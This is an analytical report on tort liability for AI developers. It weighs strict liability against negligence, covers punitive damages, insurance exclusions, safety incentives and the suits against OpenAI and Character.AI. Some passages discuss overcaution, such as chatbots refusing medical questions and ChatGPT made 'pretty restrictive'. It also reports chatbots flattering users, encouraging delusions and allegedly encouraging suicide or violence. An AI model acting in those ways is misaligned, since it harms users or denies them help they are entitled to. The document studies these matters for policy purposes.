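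Courts have also usually limited this kind of liability to people who carry out the dangerous activity themselves, rather than those who sell dangerous things. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court refused to hold a gun maker strictly liable because the danger came from someone's use of the gun. A developer that releases open weights looks much like a seller, but one that tests a model on its own computers is carrying out the activity itself. Strict liability would therefore fit an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion better than a crime by a customer.

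Explosives cases offer plaintiffs some help when a criminal steals a model. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), Alaska's highest court held companies strictly liable for the explosives they stored, even though thieves had deliberately set them off. The owner of a damaged building did not have to prove that the companies had guarded the explosives carelessly. Someone injured by a thief's use of stolen model weights could make a similar argument.

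An activity also fails the Restatement's test if it is "in common usage". Weil argues that training frontier models is plainly uncommon because few companies can afford the computing power. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, which would weaken that argument over time. The Restatement's commentary also treats power lines as in common usage because they reach most people's homes, even though few companies run them. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT, with its hundreds of millions of users, is common in the same sense.

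Some scholars think the law should not limit strict liability to uncommon activities. The economist Steven Shavell, in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), argues that strict liability is better than negligence at discouraging people from doing too much of a risky activity, whether or not the activity is common. Henson, in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024), thinks the existing strict liability rule fits AI because AI's creators admit that they do not know what it can do.

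### Limits on punitive damages

The punitive part of the plan faces more serious legal barriers. Courts normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil says claimants could seldom prove. He believes state courts can drop this requirement, but that seems doubtful in California, where the legislature wrote it into the Civil Code. Florida's legislature has also generally capped punitive damages at three times the compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater.

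The U.S. Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. If the smaller accident in the example caused $10 million of harm, the $990 million punitive award would be 99 times the compensation. A punitive award of nine times the compensation, or $90 million, would have an expected cost of only $0.9 million. Including compensation, the developer would then face about $1 million of the $10 million risk it created.

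The Court has sometimes allowed much higher multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. Weil could cite that case to argue that a near miss can justify a large award. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. It also explained that potential harm counts only if the claimant could have suffered it.

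That distinction is a problem for a plan that charges developers for a danger to the whole world. In the clinical trial example, almost all of the $1 trillion in possible harm would have fallen on strangers. A court might reject a developer's challenge if it saw the award as a price on risk, not as punishment, but no court has tested that reasoning. A legislature could instead require the developer to pay a penalty to the state after a near miss. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but the penalty would not depend on what one injured person had suffered.

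### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it may lead developers to withdraw features that do much more good than harm. A developer usually collects only part of the value its model creates, but strict liability could make it pay for all of the harm.

Suppose a model's answers to questions about medicines are worth $50 million a year, of which the developer collects $5 million. Even with reasonable care, wrong answers cause $8 million of harm a year. Under strict liability, the developer loses $3 million a year by answering, so it programs the model to refuse, and society loses $42 million a year in net benefits. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if it took reasonable care, so it keeps the feature.

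Liability probably drove some vaccine manufacturers out of the market before Congress protected them. The risk of losing useful products may be greater with general-purpose models because they have so many uses. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model so good at teaching programming that a novice learns enough to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet. A rule that made the developer pay for the theft might discourage it from offering the lessons.

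Weil and Shavell reply that the government should reward benefits directly. Shavell recommends "the combined use of strict liability and subsidies" in a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes. Weil notes that Congress already spends billions on AI grants and tax credits. He regards letting developers pass risks to others as a badly targeted subsidy. In the example, people who got wrong answers from the model would bear $8 million of harm so that everyone else could get cheaper advice.

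The subsidy would be hard to target. A general grant of $100 million would not change the developer's decision about medicines, because the developer would still save $3 million by refusing to answer. The government would have to pay specifically for answers about medicines, and for thousands of other features whose value nobody can measure precisely. Ramakrishnan doubts that any agency could run such a scheme or that Congress would create one.

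This objection seems strong for everyday uses of AI, but weaker for a few very dangerous ones. Most people gain little from a public chatbot's ability to design a new virus, and the possible harm is enormous. Weil also points out that liability need not reduce benefits if developers can make their models safer while keeping them useful. In the example, spending $1 million on a safety check that prevented $4 million of the harm would reduce costs to $5 million, so the developer would break even on the feature.

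### Limiting strict liability to the worst dangers

Lawmakers could apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, but Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could define those capabilities clearly. A model that can attack a power grid without human help is surely dangerous, but a court would also have to classify models that find weaknesses in sophisticated code and models that find them only in simple code. These models differ mainly in how much risk they create, which negligence law already considers. Security teams also use the same abilities to protect their systems.

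A different approach defines the danger by its results. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable only for catastrophes, defined as harm that includes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill would cover models that are capable of such harm and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The computing threshold could miss a dangerous model trained efficiently.

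The bill would remove several obstacles that a judge would face. It would declare frontier AI development ultrahazardous whenever it caused a catastrophe, so the exceptions for sellers and common activities would no longer matter. A developer that released open weights would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill would also ban liability waivers, forced arbitration, and contracts that make other companies cover a developer's liability.

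But the bill would impose strict liability only after a catastrophe, when the developer may have too little money to pay. Weil wants the developer to pay most of the cost after a smaller accident, which the bill would leave to existing law. The bill would help victims collect whatever the developer has, but it would not by itself make the developer take account of a trillion-dollar risk.

### Blenders, bombs and contracts

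Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, objects to placing responsibility on developers of general-purpose models. In a statement to the U.S. Senate, he compared regulating large AI models to regulating powerful electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he argues that if manufacturers had to pay whenever someone used a motor harmfully, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. He thinks safety depends on the application, so liability should generally fall on whoever builds a product for a particular use.

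The motor analogy is a good objection to strict liability for misuse, and Ramakrishnan agrees with it on that point. It is less persuasive against negligence, which does not make a motor maker liable merely because somebody built a bomb. The maker can be liable if the motor itself is defective, and a similar rule for component suppliers protected some of Google's conduct in *Garcia*. A developer that runs its own chatbot has built an application as well as a model and can often watch how people use it.

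Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, would rely more on contracts. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* notes that contracts decided most liability questions before tort law expanded. Ball suggests that AI systems could negotiate a separate contract for each commercial use of an AI agent, based on an estimate of its risks. The developer might give a florist generous protection and a hospital much less. In return for joining the system, developers would receive protection from tort claims.

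Ball argues that customers would benefit from knowing in advance what compensation they would receive, whereas a lawsuit can bring a fortune or nothing. He does not think developers can simply defend the present situation, because he expects courts to extend liability to software whatever legislatures do. He also suggests more familiar compromises, such as protecting developers that follow industry best practice. He says contracts alone would not deal with catastrophes.

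The main weakness of this plan is how it treats people outside the contract. Ball would let the contracts include compensation for them, but neither the pharmacy chain nor the developer has much reason to be generous to the injured cyclist. Legislators would have to set a minimum payment for him, which would make the plan more like compulsory insurance than a private bargain. Without that minimum, the protection from tort claims could leave him worse off than he is now.

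### What would still stand in a claimant's way

Ramakrishnan's changes would help two groups most. People such as the retired teacher could recover financial losses caused by conduct that resembles a crime. ChatGPT users who allege psychosis without a physical injury might be able to sue if the chatbot's conduct was outrageous enough. The shop owner who paid tax penalties after a chatbot's honest mistake would still have to rely on the exception for negligent misstatement.

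Weil's strict liability proposal would not help the teacher, because the rule for abnormally dangerous activities covers only physical harm to people and property. It might not help the Raine family either, because the rule applies only to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous, and Weil mainly has large-scale disasters in mind.

Victims of a user's crime would still face obstacles under both proposals. The wider duty covers a model's own behaviour, so it would help Vandana Joshi only if a person who encouraged the Florida State gunman as ChatGPT allegedly did would have committed a crime or intentional tort. Ramakrishnan thinks judges may even need to dismiss more suits early when the claim is that a model merely supplied useful facts, to protect the benefits of open access to information.

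| Obstacle | Ramakrishnan's wider duty and malfunction rule | Weil's strict liability and punitive damages | Professional standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely financial loss | Removed if the model's conduct resembles fraud or a similar wrong | Remains | Lower for clients, remains for most strangers |
| Emotional harm alone | Removed if the conduct is outrageous enough | Remains | Mostly remains |
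| Proof of carelessness | Easier after a clear malfunction | Removed | Harder, except for plainly bad practice |
| A user's suicide | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| A third party's crime | Mostly remains | Lower for stolen models, remains for most sales and open releases | Remains |
| Waivers and arbitration | Remain | Remain unless a statute bans them | Remain |
| Free speech and Section 230 | Remain | Remain | Remain |

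## How liability changes developers' safety work

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about which liability rule would make developers careful, but both assume that developers respond to the prospect of paying damages. This incentive works best when a developer expects to pay for about as much harm as its carelessness causes. Many obstacles to negligence suits reduce the amount a developer expects to pay, and other problems would remain even if courts removed them all.

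### A $40 million precaution

Suppose a developer can spend $40 million on testing and monitoring that would cut the chance of a $1 billion harm from 10 percent to 5 percent. The precaution prevents $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth the money, and a developer that has to pay for all the harm will take it. If legal rules exclude 60 percent of the loss from liability, the developer expects to save only 5 percent of $400 million, or $20 million, and will skip it. Any exclusion above 20 percent would change the decision.

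These figures are for a developer that pays for any accident, as it would under strict liability. Negligence gives a stronger incentive, because a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing even if an accident happens. Taking the precaution therefore eliminates its 10 percent chance of paying. This saves an expected $100 million if it would be liable for the whole loss, but only $40 million, the cost of the precaution, if the rules exclude 60 percent of the loss. This added incentive shrinks if the developer cannot predict what a jury will accept as reasonable care.

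Some obstacles leave real losses uncompensated. A user left with a lasting psychosis may recover nothing because the harm is emotional, and under several liability, the share of damages that a jury assigns to a gunman who has no money may go unpaid. Practical problems leave more losses uncompensated. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that when a criminal uses a model to help steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

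Other exclusions can prevent excessive caution. Suppose $300 million of the $1 billion loss is sales that moved from one shop to another. Society has lost only $700 million, so the precaution prevents $35 million of harm and is not worth its $40 million cost. A developer liable for the full $1 billion would still take the precaution. The bar on purely financial losses corrects this, but crudely, because it may also exclude real costs such as Hugging Face's investigation. Dismissing suits over plain factual information can similarly protect the many people who use it well.

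### Harms larger than the developer can pay for

A developer with $5 billion can lose no more than that, whether an accident causes $200 billion of harm or $1 trillion. In Ramakrishnan's example, a $200 billion catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening without precautions, and the developer can choose among three safety regimes. The totals below, calculated from his figures, add the cost of each regime to the expected payment or harm. The last column assumes that a jury would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care.

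| Regime | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Total for society | Total for developer, strict liability | Total for developer, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

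The developer saves most by choosing the basic safety regime under strict liability, but it chooses the advanced one under negligence because that frees it from liability. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can argue internally that following best practice offers some protection against ruin under negligence but none under strict liability.

His further claim that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime seems doubtful on these figures. The developer's expected loss is at most 2 percent of $5 billion, or $100 million, so liability limited to the company's assets would not make a $200 million regime worth its cost. If juries required the comprehensive regime, a developer that cared only about money would go back to the basic one.

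A developer close to insolvency may even take more risks. Suits last for years, and during that time a company that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose. Suppose it owns $5 billion and expects to owe $20 billion. A rushed release with a 1 in 5 chance of earning $30 billion could save it, and if the release causes another disaster, the shareholders lose nothing more. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability weakens this temptation somewhat, because the developer might still win the first case and a jury might hold its later recklessness against it. A government bailout might not remove the temptation, because executives could still lose their own money and standing.

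Some harms are beyond any court. As Weil observes in Noema, nobody could sue over human extinction.

### Reasons not to investigate or disclose

If a model encourages delusions in a safety test and the developer releases it anyway, the test record helps a claimant prove that the developer knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. A developer may therefore prefer not to test. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI, because society depends on a few companies to find out what their models can do. In industries such as cars and chemicals, regulators can require tests, recalls or disclosure.

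The General Motors ignition-switch case shows that liability can both discourage record-keeping and expose a hazard. Some GM cars had a switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. The company's own investigation found in 2014 that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. But a lawsuit helped expose the fault. An engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, discovered that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number. GM began recalling the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

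Negligence and strict liability discourage investigation in different ways. Under negligence, a developer has more to fear from evidence that it knew about a risk, but a jury can also find it careless for not investigating. Under strict liability, it has more to fear from evidence that its model caused the harm, because the claimant needs to prove little else. In Ramakrishnan's example, victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to trace the attack to a model with open weights than to one whose developer logs its use. Both rules therefore give the developer a perverse reason to release the weights, but only negligence offsets that reason with the risk that a jury will find the release careless.

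Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues are more optimistic about record-keeping in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry which found that thorough documentation of safety governance can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. That is plausible for a company that fixes the problems it finds, but documentation is unlikely to protect one that records a serious danger and carries on without addressing it.

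Disclosure after an accident raises the same problem. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what OpenAI's models did during the July intrusion, and that OpenAI had not agreed. OpenAI may have had reasons other than liability, such as security, but the log would help a claimant as well as other companies defending their systems.

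A developer might also hesitate to fix a chatbot in case the fix looks like an admission. California evidence law partly removes this worry, because a claimant cannot use a later safety improvement to prove negligence. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in a strict liability claim. The Raines might therefore be able to use OpenAI's later changes to support their strict liability claim but not their negligence claim. Federal courts generally exclude such evidence for both types of claim.

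Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider several penalties:

- Failure to discover or disclose: a developer that wrongfully injured someone would pay extra damages if it had not found and disclosed the incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so.
- Failure to use outsiders: it would pay extra if it had not employed competent, independent experts to look periodically for that kind of risk.
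- Personal liability: if it caused a catastrophe without having employed such experts, its officers and directors would have to compensate the victims themselves.
- Failure to match a competitor: the developer, its officers and its directors could all face sanctions after a catastrophe if a comparable developer was using a precaution that might have prevented it.

All of these depend on somebody holding the developer liable. Suppose disclosing an incident would make a $10 million judgment certain, while silence leaves a 20 percent chance of one. Silence has an expected cost of $2 million, and the penalty for it would have to exceed $40 million to make disclosure cheaper. Independent investigators would probably help more than a larger penalty, because they make incidents harder to hide. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that such penalties would be enough.

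### Refusals and abandoned markets

Developers can pay heavily for a harmful answer but seldom pay for an unhelpful refusal. A patient who waits too long to see a doctor because a chatbot would not discuss her symptoms is unlikely to sue, let alone win. Negligence law reduces this imbalance by letting juries weigh the value of the answers, but Ramakrishnan concedes that legal costs and mistaken verdicts could still make developers too cautious.

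In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about mental health. He said the restrictions had made it less useful to many people without mental health problems, and that the company would relax them. He did not blame liability for the restrictions, and the episode suggests that competition for users can limit how many requests a developer has its model refuse.

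A developer can also leave a market, such as by excluding children or refusing to supply hospitals. Under strict liability, this may be the only way to stop paying for accidents that care cannot prevent, whereas under negligence a careful developer can stay in the market. Hyperdimensional warns that tort liability could bring the dynamism of the software industry to "a dramatic halt". That seems exaggerated for negligence claims over physical injury, which developers already face. The concern is more serious for small companies that could not afford to defend even a weak suit.

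### What OpenAI and Character.AI changed

Both companies changed their chatbots after bereaved families sued them. The table lists the main changes, the companies' stated reasons, and the other pressures on them at the time.

| Change | Date | Stated reason | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI gives under-18s a separate model | December 2024 | To make sensitive or suggestive answers less likely | Families in Texas had sued days earlier |
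| OpenAI adds parental controls | Announced September 2, 2025, launched September 29 | To help families set suitable limits; OpenAI said the work was already under way | The Raines had sued on August 26, with wide publicity |
| OpenAI starts predicting users' ages | Announced September 16, 2025, introduced from January 20, 2026 | To put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom | A Senate hearing the same day, and a federal inquiry that had begun on September 11 |
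| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Announced October 29, 2025, in force by November 25 | News reports and regulators' questions about the effects on teenagers | A new California law on companion chatbots, and a Senate bill to keep minors off them |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Announced January 29, 2026, in force February 13 | Only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day | Several suits blamed this model for deaths |

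OpenAI's parental controls are the best evidence that suits affect developers' safety work, because the company announced them a week after the Raines sued. But the suit's effect is hard to separate from that of the publicity it attracted. Newspapers reported the family's allegations immediately, long before any court could consider OpenAI's defences. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that litigation deters companies more by damaging their reputations than by making them pay. If that is right, a suit can change a developer's behaviour even when a legal rule will eventually defeat the suit.

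Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats looks more like a response to government than to the lawsuits. It came five months after Judge Conway let Garcia's claims proceed, but 16 days after California's governor signed the chatbot law and one day after senators introduced their bill. In explaining the decision, the company mentioned regulators and the press but not the suits. It still faced those suits, however, and settled with Garcia less than three months later.

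The retirement of GPT-4o is weaker evidence. OpenAI first removed the model in early August 2025, before the Raines sued, and brought it back after subscribers complained. The suits may have made OpenAI more willing to disappoint subscribers the second time, but the drop in use that the company reported is also enough to explain the retirement.

Companies also changed their chatbots without facing a comparable suit. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, after users complained. That August, Meta restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers, two weeks after Reuters reported that internal guidelines had allowed "sensual" conversations with children. Publicity and political pressure can therefore be enough to prompt changes. The timing of these changes doesn't show whether they made users safer.

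### Evidence from medicine, vaccines and cars

Medicine offers the most evidence on whether liability improves safety, because American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times. In 2020, Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no significant link between a greater risk of liability and better care. In 2022, however, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that hospital safety gradually worsened in states that had capped damages.

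Liability can also cause waste. Active-duty American soldiers cannot sue over treatment in military hospitals, but family members treated there can. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference to study the effect of immunity, and reported in 2019 that it reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 percent without measurably harming patients. The extra tests and treatments encouraged by the threat of suits seem comparable to a chatbot's needless refusals.

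Malpractice liability has only a weak effect on safety, perhaps partly because few injured patients sue. Researchers compared New York hospital records from 1984 with malpractice claims and estimated that fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence had filed a claim. Insurance weakens the effect further, since a doctor's premium usually depends more on specialty and location than on personal record. AI developers, by contrast, bear much of their own risk. But many people misled by a chatbot may never realise it, and so would not sue.

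Malpractice suits had a more encouraging effect in anaesthesia. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying insurers' files on closed malpractice claims, and it adopted monitoring standards in 1986. Reviewers of the files later concluded that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries. The suits helped because insurers shared what they had learned from them. Families' suits against AI developers may never help in this way if the companies settle confidentially.

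Liability can drive companies out of a useful market, as happened with vaccines. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the makers of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough faced only nine suits from 1978 to 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault compensation fund and limits on suits.

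The protection may also have slowed safety improvements. Japan had been using a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects since 1981, but American regulators did not approve one for infants until 1996. Nobody knows whether the threat of suits would have brought one to the American market sooner.

Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that traffic deaths rose where no-fault insurance laws limited drivers' liability, but David Loughran of the RAND Corporation had found no such effect in 2001. Large companies probably calculate their legal risks more carefully than drivers do, so these studies may understate how much liability would change developers' behavior.

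### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Insurance can preserve or remove a developer's incentive to take care. If an insurer covers the whole $1 billion harm for a fixed premium, the $40 million precaution saves the developer nothing. If the insurer cuts the premium by $50 million for developers that take the precaution, they have a reason to take it. To preserve the incentive, an insurer therefore has to be able to tell careful developers from careless ones.

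So far, insurers have mostly tried to avoid the risk. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the body that drafts standard American policy wording has written three exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general business policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an even wider exclusion for some professional and management policies, which CSIS quotes as applying to "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

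CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April. Insurers may not use the exclusions even after approval. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies by November.

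These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. If the pharmacy chain in the running example lost its cover, the injured cyclist would have more reason to pursue the developer, and the chain would have more reason to demand that the developer promise to compensate it. Developers have started to make some such promises. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities as it prepared to go public, and warned that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover.

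Developers already bear much of their liability risk themselves. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million in insurance for emerging AI risks, although people familiar with the policy disputed the amount. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle suits. Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims, five times OpenAI's reported coverage. Limited insurance gives a solvent developer more reason to be careful, but it leaves less money for victims if the developer becomes insolvent.

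Specialist insurers have begun to sell cover for AI. CSIS reports limits of up to $25 million per customer from Armilla and $50 million from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Some of this cover depends on safety work. Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool whose performance it has evaluated, and Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI before it covers them. But these policies are small, and ordinary business insurers generally do not price AI risks at all. No public evidence shows that a leading developer pays a lower premium because it tests its models more thoroughly.

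Experience with cyber insurance suggests that the link between premiums and safety may stay weak. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' risks. The insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and most set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a customer that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers also lacked data, because victims hid attacks to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

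Schwarcz and Wolff explain that the lawyers insurers supplied to oversee investigations sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case a claimant used the record in court. This made the data worse, so insurers could not learn which safeguards worked. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims, businesses consider how* (2026) gives a slightly more hopeful account, in which insurers' advice improved as incidents accumulated. Regulation also became more active after an attack on a major American oil pipeline, so insurers were not the only cause of better security.

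AI looks harder to insure because one faulty model could injure the customers of thousands of businesses at once. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed compulsory insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's, where Congress limited operators' liability in 1957. CSIS agrees that government may have to cover the largest losses, but notes that a nuclear accident happens at one known site under one regulator. Government cover would also weaken developers' incentive to prevent harm unless they had to meet safety conditions to qualify. Kierans and colleagues note that a cap on liability does not reduce the harm a company can do.

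Insurance problems also affect the choice between liability rules. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that the usual case for strict liability is biased because it leaves out the cost of insurance. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, requiring insurance in place of liability would probably not make companies bear the costs they impose on others, since the insurer would have little to pay.

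### Rules before harm or liability after it

Liability has some advantages over regulation, besides letting a court see how a particular system failed. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company may find it harder to influence dozens of courts than one agency. Regulators can also miss dangers that lawsuits expose. The federal car safety agency twice considered formally investigating the GM cars and decided against it.

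For these reasons, Weil would make liability the main part of AI governance, but not all of it. In *The Limits of Liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that liability would do little to restrain governments, because they are often immune from suits and their officials care more about political consequences than financial ones. It would also be weak if a government took over the leading developers.

Ramakrishnan relies less on liability than he used to. In a 2024 newspaper article, he argued that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought they were appearing, and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, with independent experts or officials checking that they do. Van der Merwe and colleagues also favour combining liability with regulation, and would choose regulation if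 they could have only one.

The combination seems better for the largest risks. In the insolvency example, only a rule that applies before the accident could make the developer buy the comprehensive regime. Regulation can also address harms that no particular person can sue over, such as election interference. It works before harm occurs, whereas a final judgment in a tort suit can take years or decades.

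Requiring disclosure is the easiest first step, because courts, insurers and regulators all lack information about how models fail. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore prefer the reporting duties in California's SB 53 to an earlier bill that relied more on liability. They note that the law caps penalties for major incidents at $1 million. A fine of that size would not persuade a developer to spend $40 million on a precaution. The reports could still encourage such spending indirectly, by helping insurers set premiums and helping claimants prove what a developer knew.

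Regulators have many of the same gaps in knowledge as insurers, and badly chosen rules can produce paperwork instead of safety, which AI Frontiers calls "accountability theatre". Kierans and colleagues describe how Japan's nuclear industry formally complied with the rules but let serious dangers persist before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Liability offers some protection against this, because a claimant can argue that reasonable care required more than the rules did. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore urge legislators to be cautious about giving immunity to every developer that complies.
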